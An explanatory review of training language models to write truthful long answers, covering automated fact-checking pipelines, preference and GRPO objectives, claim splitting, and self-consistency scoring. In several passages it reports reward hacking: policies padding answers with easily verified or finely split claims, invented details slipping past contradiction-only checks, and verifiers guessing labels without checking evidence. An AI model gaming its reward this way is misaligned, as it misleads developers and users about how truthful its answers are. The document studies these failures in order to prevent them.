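# Training language models to write truthful long answers with automated fact-checking feedback

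## What factuality feedback is and why it is used

Factuality feedback is a way of training a large language model to make fewer false statements. Other models split each answer into short statements, check whether each one is true, and combine the results into a score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers developed the method mainly for long answers, such as biographies or explanations of medical conditions, which can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false.

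*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the process with a short model-written biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The biography gets his birthplace, Paris, right but gives his birth year as 1951 instead of 1955, calls him a flutist, and credits him with bestselling albums alongside the "violinist" Lang Lang, who is a pianist. GPT-3.5 rewrites the passage as claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris." Another model, the verifier, decides whether evidence supports each claim. The evidence may be a Wikipedia article or, when no documents are used, how consistently a language model gives the same answer when asked the matching question many times. The whole pipeline, from extraction to verdict, is called the checker. If the checker extracts T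 claims and finds S of them supported, the answer's factual precision is S/T and its hallucination rate is 1 − S/T. For the two birth claims alone, S is 1 and T is 2, so the precision is one half.

Suppose the same model, asked again, produces a biography that mentions the cello and 1955, and the checker scores it higher. The two answers form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one, and training shifts probability towards the better one. After training, the model answers without the checker and without looking anything up. One weakness of this method is that a biography containing only the claim that Ma was born in Paris has a precision of 1. Raising the measured reward without producing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and much of the work on factuality rewards goes into preventing it.

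People could do the checking instead, but they are slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues report that the professional fact-checkers for *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) needed about nine minutes per biography, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. *FActScore* gives similar figures of $4 per biography and about 25 minutes for a batch of three, even though a model had already drafted the lists of claims. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system that wrote them. At $4 and nine minutes each, checking the 2,960 training biographies that Tian and colleagues used would have cost nearly $12,000 and taken about 440 hours, for one small experiment. Methods that score new answers throughout training would need fact-checkers available at every step.

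### Why ordinary training leaves false claims

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like, but neither stage directly trains the model to be truthful.

Pre-training rewards a model for assigning high probability to its training text. Tian and colleagues imagine a model that always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born. It is nearly always right, but it gets a high loss whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, gets a lower loss.

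Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give this a mathematical form. They relate generation to a simpler task: to say whether a plausible statement is valid or an error, where half the test cases are valid statements and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier here, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, with E the set of plausible errors. For a model trained on error-free text they prove that

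$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The left side is the probability that the model generates an error, err<sub>class</sub> is its error rate as a classifier, V is the set of valid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pre-training. For example, a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if it was not in the training data, the model cannot distinguish it from the 364 wrong dates. The model's classification error on such facts approaches one half, |V|/|E| is tiny, and the bound on generated errors approaches one. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's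 birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

The theorem does not make false statements inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" never errs, though it fits the language it was trained on poorly. Post-training could therefore remove many of the errors, although in practice it can also add some.

One reason is the text used for fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which the model imitates example answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the model Llama-2 7B write biographies using retrieved documents, which raised their factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. But when they fine-tuned the model on these biographies, it scored 35.7%, slightly below the 37.9% of a copy fine-tuned on biographies the model had written unaided. Their explanation is that imitating facts new to the model encourages it to state things it does not know.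 The gap here is small, but it was much larger in a similar comparison with preference pairs.

The other reason to use factuality feedback is that a reward learned from human preferences doesn't penalise errors the raters overlook. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in model outputs and another group to rate overall quality from 1 to 5. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing to answer had the largest weight and factual errors had little. A second experiment used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with careful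 annotations by Hosking and colleagues. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the tone was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality at 0.68, although it is hard to say which drives the other.

Automated judges similarly favor confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leading one on a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with that admission, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

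The evidence on length is more mixed. Lin and colleagues attribute part of the false content to rewards that favour long, detailed answers, which is plausible because every added claim could be wrong. Earlier studies, summarised in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), found that model judges favour longer answers even more than people do, but not all newer judges do so. Several of the recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised long correct answers, apparently because their makers had overcorrected. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 picked the longer of two answers of unequal length 49.4% of the time on one benchmark, where the longer answer was better 49.9% of the time. The way general judges treat confidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt them as a safeguard for truth than any fixed preference for length.

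### Hallucination, factuality and honesty

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a model's plausible falsehoods, and it covers two kinds of failure. An extrinsic hallucination, the kind factuality feedback targets, is a statement that conflicts with established facts about the world or has no support in them, like the flute in the biography of Ma. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts what the user supplied, such as a document to summarise. Kalai and colleagues give a simple example in which DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the word was in the prompt.

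Definitions of hallucination vary a little. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (T. Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that cannot be verified from the model's training data. Outsiders can seldom search that data, so Chen and colleagues also check answers against web documents. In this practical sense, factuality is agreement with evidence, and the choice of evidence matters. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. A checker that used only Wikipedia would have counted all three as hallucinations.

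Honesty, unlike factuality, is agreement between what a model states and what it believes, where its belief can simply be the answer it gives consistently when asked directly. A model that repeats a common error it absorbed in training is honest but wrong. A model that answers "1955" to every direct question about Ma's birth but writes 1951 in his biography has the fact and fails to use it. FAITH, a 2026 training method by Dong and colleagues, builds this distinction into its reward. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), FAITH samples several answers to each training question and uses their consistency to estimate whether the model possesses the knowledge and, separately, whether its answer reflects that knowledge. The reward depends on which of the four combinations results. A checker that only compares claims with documents doesn't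 make this distinction, so it gives a lucky guess as much credit as a known fact. A checker that relies on the model's own consistency measures something closer to honesty, and it tracks the truth only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be correct.

### How a score changes the model

The model in training is called the policy, written π<sub>θ</sub>. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and a reward r(x, y) scores the answer. Maximising the reward alone invites reward hacking, so the common objective subtracts a cost for drifting away from the starting model:

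$$\max_{\theta}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\rho_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

Both averages run over the training prompts and the answers that the policy generates. The ratio ρ<sub>θ</sub>(x, y) is the policy's probability for the answer divided by the probability under π<sub>ref</sub>, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The average of the ratio's logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the KL penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy near its old behaviour, including its skill at unrelated tasks, while a small β lets the reward change the policy more. T. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 for a model with eight billion parameters and 0.003 for one with four billion.

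Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches this objective from stored preference pairs. The policy π* that maximises the objective satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where c depends on the prompt alone. It cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the log-ratio can stand in for the reward and no separate reward model is necessary. With y<sub>w</sub> the better answer and y<sub>l</sub> the worse, DPO minimises

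$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big),$$

where σ is the function that maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. At the outset both ratios equal one and the loss is log 2. It falls as the policy comes to favour the better answer over the worse one more strongly than the starting model did. The checker needs to run only once, before training. The price is that the stored answers do not change, while the policy does, so they may come to resemble its current output less and less.

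Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works on fresh answers instead. An older algorithm for live training, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses an additional network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and takes the group's own average as the yardstick:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)} .$$

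Training makes answers with a positive advantage A<sub>i</sub> more likely and those with a negative one less likely, but limits how much credit a single update can gain from changing the policy. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 otherwise, and two of eight answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and give no information about which answer to prefer. The checker has to score every new answer during training, and T. Chen and colleagues note that retrieval and verification can easily become the bottleneck.

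### From human raters to live checking

Factuality feedback grew out of OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), which learned to support their answers with passages from web pages. In both, people judged the evidence, and their ratings supplied the training signal. FActScore introduced automatic scoring of long answers in 2023, and later that year Tian and colleagues turned such scores into preference pairs. In 2024 Lin and colleagues' FLAME extended training on stored pairs from single tasks to general instructions, while Huang and Chen's FactAlign replaced pairs with good-or-bad labels on whole answers and single sentences. Live reinforcement learning followed in 2025. X. Chen and colleagues at Meta combined precision, detail and relevance in one reward, while T. Chen and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gave a reward of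 one only to answers in which the verifier found no contradiction with the retrieved documents. By 2026 other researchers were using both methods as baselines, for instance in *Only Say What You Know* (2026). Claim-based scoring checks what an answer contains but not whether it includes what a rich answer should, so *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewarded coverage of a list of relevant information. In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods from this literature, including FLAME, FactAlign and X. Chen's. None reproduced in full, and on a common benchmark none improved significantly on the untrained starting model, except in two results on long answers.

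## Splitting an answer into claims and checking them against documents

A checker that relies on documents extracts claims from the answer, rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, drops those that no document could settle, retrieves evidence for the rest, and gives each a verdict. Three pipelines have become standard. FActScore, from Min and colleagues, checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE, from Wei and colleagues (2024), uses Google Search and is meant for other subjects too. VeriScore, from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), also searches the web but extracts only claims that a reader could verify, and it has since served as a training reward.

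Suppose a model, asked who Michael Collins was, gives this answer:

> Michael Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969. NASA had selected him as an astronaut in 1965. He was the mission's guardian angel. He kept a chess set in his office.

The first sentence is true. The second gives the wrong year, because NASA selected Collins in 1963. The third is a figure of speech, and the fourth is made up, and no document is likely to mention it.

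### From sentences to claims

FActScore splits the answer into sentences and gives each one to a language model, originally InstructGPT, along with eight worked examples. One example breaks a sentence about Collins into claims that include "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot", the same claim with "for the Apollo 11 mission" added, and then with "in 1969" added. Split the same way, the first sentence above yields three claims, each containing the one before. The second yields two, that NASA selected him as an astronaut and that it did so in 1965. The last two sentences yield one each, for a total of seven.

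Answers are split into claims smaller than a sentence because sentences are often only partly right. In ChatGPT's biographies, Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. But InstructGPT tended to split sentences too finely. The human experts who revised its lists of claims merged claims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%.

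"NASA had selected him" is of little use as a search query because it doesn't say who "he" is. FActScore leaves such pronouns in its claims. Song and colleagues quote one example, "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't name its subject, the actor Lanny Flaherty. This matters little in biographies, since FActScore looks for evidence only on the Wikipedia page of the person in the prompt. SAFE searches the whole web, so it adds a step in which a model rewrites vague references. VeriScore avoids this step by also showing the extractor up to three sentences before the one in question, one sentence after it, and the user's question. The extractor can then write "NASA selected Michael Collins as an astronaut in 1965" directly.

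Splitting a sentence into claims can lose the connection between them, which is a harder problem than unclear pronouns. If a splitter drops the word "while", for example, it can turn a false sentence into two true claims. The FActScore guidelines for human annotators discuss a sentence stating that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at Sorbonne University. Annotators should accept the claim that she was at the Sorbonne only if she was there when she won.

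The pipelines differ most in how they handle irrelevant claims. FActScore keeps every claim. Its human annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant, for example the claim that a certain programme is a TV show when the actress in question had not appeared in it. The automatic version labels claims only as true or false, so it would give credit for that claim. SAFE adds a relevance check, which uses a model to filter out claims that aren't worth checking, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed verifiable claims.

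VeriScore filters out unverifiable claims during extraction. It prompts a model to extract claims that describe a single event or state, with all the modifiers of time, place or relation needed to identify it, and to ignore advice, fiction and opinion. The filter appears to work, since in GPT-4's answers it found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence of biography, 0.92 per sentence of ordinary chat and 0.03 per sentence of creative writing.

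Song and colleagues also asked three raters to compare the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from the same texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAFE because it left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and the raters had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content.

### Evidence and verdict

For each claim, FActScore retrieves five passages of up to 256 tokens (word fragments) from the person's Wikipedia page. It puts them into a prompt with the claim and the question "True or False?", then compares the probabilities that the verifier assigns to the two answers. Weaker verifiers sometimes rely on what sounds plausible instead of on the passages. One of them answered "true" to the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian because of his name, although a passage described him as a Canadian architect. Min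 and colleagues therefore tested a variant with a second model, which hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates from the retrieved text how likely that word is. This variant counts a claim as supported only if both methods accept it, and the second method rejected the claim about Oboh.

SAFE lets a model write a Google query, read the results and write further queries before judging a claim. VeriScore searches once per claim, using the claim as the query, and gives the verifier the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. Human annotators who checked such results found that the top one supported or contradicted the claim in 35.6% of cases, and the tenth in 13.3%.

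| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Every claim, one sentence at a time | Same prompt as FActScore | Verifiable claims only |
| Making claims self-contained | No | Separate rewriting step | During extraction, from nearby sentences |
| Dropping claims | No | Relevance check | During extraction |
| Evidence | Five passages from the person's Wikipedia page | Several Google searches per claim | One Google search per claim |
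| Collins paragraph, supported claims | 4 of 7 | 4 of 5, if the check drops the last two sentences | 1 of 3 |

Even if every verdict is correct, as the last row assumes, the factual precision of the same short paragraph is 57%, 80% or 33%, depending on the pipeline. VeriScore gives the lowest figure because it counts the true first sentence as one claim, while FActScore's prompt splits it into three. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless we know which pipeline produced it, and a model in training can raise its score by writing the kinds of true sentences that the splitter breaks into many claims.

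### How large a claim should be

The counts differ just as much in practice. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) ran the FActScore and VeriScore prompts on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. For text from the search assistant PerplexityAI, the FActScore prompt produced an average of 10.76 claims per sentence and the VeriScore prompt produced 2.49.

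Splitting an answer very finely produces near-duplicate and trivial claims. From one sentence, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house exists, the answer gets some credit regardless of its other errors. Other sentences cannot be split without losing the argument that needs checking. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement.

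One might still expect small claims to be easier to verify. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tested this with a measure they call atomicity:

$$\text{atomicity}=\log_2(\text{number of single facts in the claim}).$$

Atomicity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. The researchers took single facts that Min's annotators had approved and repeatedly merged them in pairs, up to sixteen facts per claim. They also split single facts into claims that each carried only part of the fact. For example, they split "The String is a collection of poetry" into "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry". They then measured each verifier's confidence, which is the absolute difference between its probabilities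 for "true" and "false".

With retrieved evidence, the verifier Llama3-8B was most confident when checking single facts, an instruction-tuned Llama-7B when checking pairs, and a small T5 model when checking groups of four. The T5 result is not very informative, because that model's confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all claim sizes. The differences were substantial for the two Llama models, and confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.88 across datasets and claim sizes.

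Lu and colleagues then trained a small network of 4.73 million parameters to choose the size. At each step it decides whether to split a claim in two or leave it alone, and its reward is the resulting change in the verifier's confidence. The language models that split and verify the claims are not trained further. Lu and colleagues call the method dynamic decomposition and report average gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with four fixed ways of splitting.

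The accuracy gain holds only for claims from PerplexityAI. Lu and colleagues call the improvements for ChatGPT's claims negligible, but on claims with four facts, dynamic decomposition with retrieval was less accurate (0.652) than all four fixed methods (0.809 to 0.887). The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT's claims are more complex and were too hard for the verifier, so it became more confident without becoming more accurate.

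A simpler explanation may be that splitting a claim into fewer parts gives the verifier fewer chances to reject it, since the whole claim counts as true only if the verifier accepts every part. Several of the fixed methods had the same scores, 0.835 on the ChatGPT claims and 0.392 on the PerplexityAI ones, which looks like the result of rejecting every claim. If so, most of the merged ChatGPT claims were false and most of the PerplexityAI ones were true, and a splitter that led to more acceptances would lose accuracy on the first set and gain it on the second. When Magomere and colleagues later ran dynamic decomposition, it produced only 1.66 claims per input on average.

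Magomere and colleagues argue that size is only one of five things that matter in a good set of claims. Each claim should be the right size for the verifier, be verifiable with evidence, follow from the original sentence, and make sense on its own. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence. Their prompt takes a model through four stages in a single call. The model first decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It then rewrites the sentence to stand alone, using the question and two sentences on either side. Next, it lists the relations that the split must preserve, such as cause, time, negation or who said what. Finally, it writes the claims. The third stage is meant to preserve words like the "while" in the Curie example.

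An eight-billion-parameter model was first trained to split sentences into claims by imitating about 13,700 examples from a much larger model, and then trained further with GRPO. The GRPO reward is the sum of three parts: one for correct formatting, one for claims that lead the verifier to the right verdict on the whole sentence, and one for passing a quality checklist that another model applies.

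Across six test settings, the trained splitter reached a macro-F1 of 71.75%, a score that averages performance on true and false inputs. The same model reached 65.51% with the FActScore prompt and 69.76% with the VeriScore prompt. Dynamic decomposition reached about 65.9%, although with a different verifier. The FActScore prompt produced 22.92 claims on average, compared with 8.33 for VeriScore and 8.14 for the trained splitter. Because the last two counts are so close, claim size cannot explain the two-point difference between those methods. The larger gap to FActScore would be expected if splitting too finely hurts performance. Without training, the four-stage prompt scored about 69.2%, slightly below VeriScore's much simpler prompt.

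Splitting also helps only if each part has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.0625 on the PHEMEPlus dataset when each part came with its own evidence. When all parts shared the evidence for the whole claim, the effect was negligible, and on another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting lowered macro-F1 by 0.0672. These results support retrieving evidence separately for each claim. All three standard pipelines do this, and it is the main reason they are slow.

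### Supported, or merely not contradicted

However the answer is split into claims, the search will find nothing that supports or contradicts the chess set in Collins's office. FActScore and VeriScore count such a claim as unsupported, just as they would a false one. T. Chen and colleagues instead use a training reward that passes an answer unless the verifier finds a contradiction between it and the retrieved documents. Under their rule, the Collins paragraph fails because of the year 1965. If the model corrected the year to 1963, the paragraph would pass with the chess set still in it.

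The more often searches are inconclusive, the more it matters whether a checker requires support for a claim or rejects only contradicted claims. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with the search results for each. The annotators judged 55% of the claims supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive, nearly always because the results did not mention some part of the claim. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single "unsupported" label. Requiring support would pass 55% of these claims, while rejecting only contradicted claims would pass 97%.

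Those annotators saw only titles and snippets. T. Chen's verifier reads passages from whole web pages, which probably reveal more contradictions. It also judges a whole answer at once, so an answer with more claims is more likely to fail. If each claim had a 2.8% chance of being contradicted, independently of the others, only about 43% of answers with 30 claims would pass. If all 30 claims had to be supported, and each had a 55% chance of being so, practically no answers would pass, and the policy would have almost nothing to learn from. An all-or-nothing reward therefore more or less requires the lenient rule.

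Both rules make mistakes when the documents don't address a claim. Requiring support penalises true statements about obscure matters, such as the memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention, and so encourages the policy to keep to well-documented facts. Checking only for contradictions does not discourage the policy from inventing details that nobody has written about.

A missing mention can also be evidence against a claim. If an actress's Wikipedia page lists her films and one is missing, she was probably not in it. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, Min and colleagues found seven that annotators could reject only after reading an entire page and finding no mention. An automatic verifier that sees only five passages can't safely reject a claim because they don't mention it. Retrieval was the main problem in another sample, of 30 claims that FActScore's ChatGPT-based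 verifier got wrong. The retrieved passages contained no direct evidence in 70% of cases, while only 3% were simply wrong verdicts despite the right passage.

### Making the checker fast enough for training

These pipelines began as evaluation tools, for which a wait of several minutes is acceptable. Song and colleagues estimated that SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps take 35 minutes for 100 claims with GPT-4 when nothing runs in parallel. The fixed text of the two prompts alone cost about $1.70. VeriScore dropped both steps and then replaced GPT-4 with smaller open models that Song and colleagues had trained on GPT-4's outputs. *VeriFastScore* (2025) based a still faster metric on VeriScore because VeriScore applies to more subjects than its predecessors.

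Live reinforcement learning requires much faster scoring. X. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Their training run used roughly 4,000 prompts with four answers each. At that rate, checking all 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days.

The original program goes through the answer sentence by sentence. The faster version uses the same method but extracts claims from all sentences in one batch, runs the web searches in parallel, and then verifies all claims in another batch. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, spread over 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs, handle both extraction and verification. The average time fell to under five seconds per answer, which would cut the 22 days to less than one. However, the checker used as many GPUs as training the policy, an eight-billion-parameter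 model.

T. Chen and colleagues reduced the work of checking answers by searching the web before training rather than during it. For each prompt, they ran a Google search using an existing reference answer as the query and stored up to ten web pages. They discarded prompts with fewer than three pages. During training, a simple keyword-based search picked the eight most relevant 512-token passages from the stored pages. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, then compared the whole answer with these passages in one pass, without extracting individual claims.

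When T. Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore for comparison, they gave the verifier four 256-token passages for each claim. For an answer with 30 claims, the verifier would read about 31,000 tokens of evidence, compared with about 4,100 in the single pass. They report that the single pass has two to four times the throughput, depending on the length of the answer, with four copies of the verifier running on eight H100s.

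The single pass also leaves far less evidence for each claim, about 140 tokens in this example. The stored pages match the reference answer, but the policy may write about something else. T. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the stored pages may not contain everything, but expect them to expose most errors. Their rule passes any claim the documents do not contradict, so gaps in the stored pages make the reward more lenient, whereas the same gaps would make a VeriScore reward harsher.

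### Verifiers that learn to search

In all of these systems, a fixed procedure determines what to search for and when to stop. Several groups have instead used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to make those decisions. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025; presented at a conference in July 2026) trained models with three billion parameters. The model receives a claim, may search a fixed collection of documents up to three times, and must return a label (support, refute or not enough information) and the evidence it relied on.

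The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{label}}\cdot w + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}} .$$

A correct label earns 2 points. The evidence term is the overlap between the model's evidence and the reference evidence, from 0 to 1, and correct formatting earns 1 point. The weight w is meant to discourage lucky guesses. For "support" and "refute", w is 1 if the model found all the reference evidence, 0.5 if it found more than half but not all, and 0 otherwise. For "not enough information", it is always 1. When He and colleagues trained a model without this weight, the share of answers that covered all the evidence dropped sharply after about sixty steps, apparently because the verifier had learned to hack its reward, as the policy can, by getting labels right without proper checking.

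After training, Qwen2.5-3B got both the label and the evidence right on 49.1% of claims in FEVER, a standard set of short claims, up from 19.0%. On HOVER, where the model has to combine several documents, this share rose from 46.3% to 53.7%. Label accuracy alone rose much less, from 62.8% to 69.6% on FEVER and from 62.3% to 63.7% on HOVER, so the model mostly learned to find and cite the right evidence. Imitating worked examples from GPT-4o brought almost no improvement.

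Refuting a claim remained the hardest task on most datasets. On FEVEROUS, one of the two datasets used in training, the trained Qwen model got both the label and the evidence right for 30.3% of true claims but only 11.2% of false ones, and GPT-4o did so for 4.1% of the false ones. The test is strict because it requires exactly the right evidence, but the results still suggest caution about rewards that depend entirely on finding contradictions. Larger untrained models were also less likely to answer "not enough information". On EX-FEVER, the other training dataset, Qwen2.5-7B got 27.0% of the claims with that label right, compared with 41.8% for the 3B model, and training raised the 3B model to 66.9%.

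In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, ProFact, to split a claim into questions, search for an answer to each, and then give a verdict. Training also rewarded the model for intermediate questions and answers that resembled those of human fact-checkers. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims checked by professional organisations, ProFact based on Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of 70.3%, against 69.2% for the best earlier system with the same model. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the gap was wider, at 68.8% against 61.0%. When ProFact was rewarded only for the final verdict, its accuracy with Qwen3-8B fell to 64.2%, which is lower than that of the earlier system.

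Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains, in *OpenFC*. Their verifier, also built on Qwen3-8B, searches the open web and can open individual pages, taking up to 30 actions per claim. They blocked fact-checking sites and all pages published after the claim to keep it from copying an existing verdict. The verifier chooses among four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

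Training had two stages. Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate 4,361 successful searches by a larger research model. GPT-5.1 had reviewed the larger model's steps and corrected them where necessary before they took effect. Qwen3-8B then went through reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that it did not yet judge reliably. A correct verdict earned 1 point, plus up to 0.15 for reaching it with few searches. The bonus applied only after more than three actions, so the model could not collect it by giving up early. Claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information" counted 1.5 times as much in the updates, because without that weight the model almost stopped learning from them.

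OpenFC's average accuracy over six datasets rose from 50.6% before training, with the same tools, to 57.7% after imitation and 70.4% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4, using its own web search without the block on fact-checking sites, scored 65.0%. But OpenFC had trained on other claims from three of the six datasets. On those three it averaged 84.1%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.4. On the other three, OpenFC averaged 56.7% and GPT-5.4 averaged 56.1%. The untrained model averaged 42.4% on these unfamiliar datasets, so training did improve accuracy on them, but only to about the level of a strong general model.

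All three studies tested their verifiers on ready-made claims from fact-checking datasets, not on claims extracted from a model's long answers. Using one as a live reward would also require many searches. OpenFC makes 9.07 searches and page visits per claim, up from 2.28 before training. For an answer with 30 claims, it would make about 270 searches and page visits, compared with VeriScore's 30 searches. A training run the size of X. Chen's would need more than four million.

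## Checking claims against what the model itself knows

If a model's own confidence already indicates which claims are true, a checker can use it instead of slow web searches for documents. A language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. A factuality reward doesn't require calibration this good, because it only has to rank the more accurate of two answers higher. A model that is overconfident by the same amount on every claim would rank them equally well.

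Using a model's confidence in place of reference documents is reasonable when the model's errors are scattered. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and the disagreement shows that it was guessing, even without a document to check against. Confidence does not reveal common errors that the model learned in training. Tian and colleagues proposed confidence scoring partly for niche subjects that lack good reference texts, but a model has probably read little about those subjects too.

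### Asking the same question twenty times

The method starts with the claims that GPT-3.5 extracted from an answer. GPT-3.5 then turns each claim into a question, which must be unambiguous. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" should become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half the model's answers might be "basketball", and the model would seem unsure of the instrument when only the question was unclear.

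A language model then answers the question 20 times, and a simple program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring words like "the". The score of claim c is the share of the largest group:

$$\text{conf}(c)=\frac{\max_k n_k}{20},$$

where n<sub>k</sub> is the number of answers in group k. If 17 of the 20 answers are "cello", two are "violin" and one is "piano", the score is 0.85. The score of the whole biography is the average over its claims. A biography with 30 claims requires 600 short answers, but no searches.

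The formula does not check whether the largest group of answers agrees with the claim. The false claim that Ma is a flutist would lead to the same question, 17 answers of "cello" and score of 0.85. The method therefore rewards biographies for sticking to questions that the model answers consistently, and relies on the model usually giving the same answers in the biography. Counting only the samples that agree with the claim would be stricter, and would give the flutist claim a score of 0.

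The confidence can also come from a model other than the one being trained. Tian and colleagues took all their samples from Llama-1 7B, even when they trained Llama-2. Training on pairs scored this way raised the factual precision of Llama-2's biographies from 70.1% to 84.6%, while training on pairs scored against Wikipedia raised it to 89.5%.

They also tested simpler and more elaborate versions, with 12 samples instead of 20. One version skips the questions and has the model fill in each name in a biography, or each noun phrase in a medical answer, again several times. Another uses GPT-3.5 to group answers that mean the same thing. A third replaces the largest group's share with entropy, −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>, where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of group k. Entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. If 17 of the 20 answers are "cello", it is 0.42 when the other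 three agree and 0.59 when all three differ. The table gives the models' factual precision after training on each kind of score.

| What the model answers again | Grouping | Score | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names or noun phrases | Same words | Largest share | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Names or noun phrases | Same words | Entropy | 69.3% | 66.0% |
| Questions about claims | Same words | Largest share | 84.0% | 67.3% |
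| Questions about claims | Same words | Entropy | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| Questions about claims | GPT-3.5 | Largest share | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Questions about claims | GPT-3.5 | Entropy | 77.8% | 66.1% |

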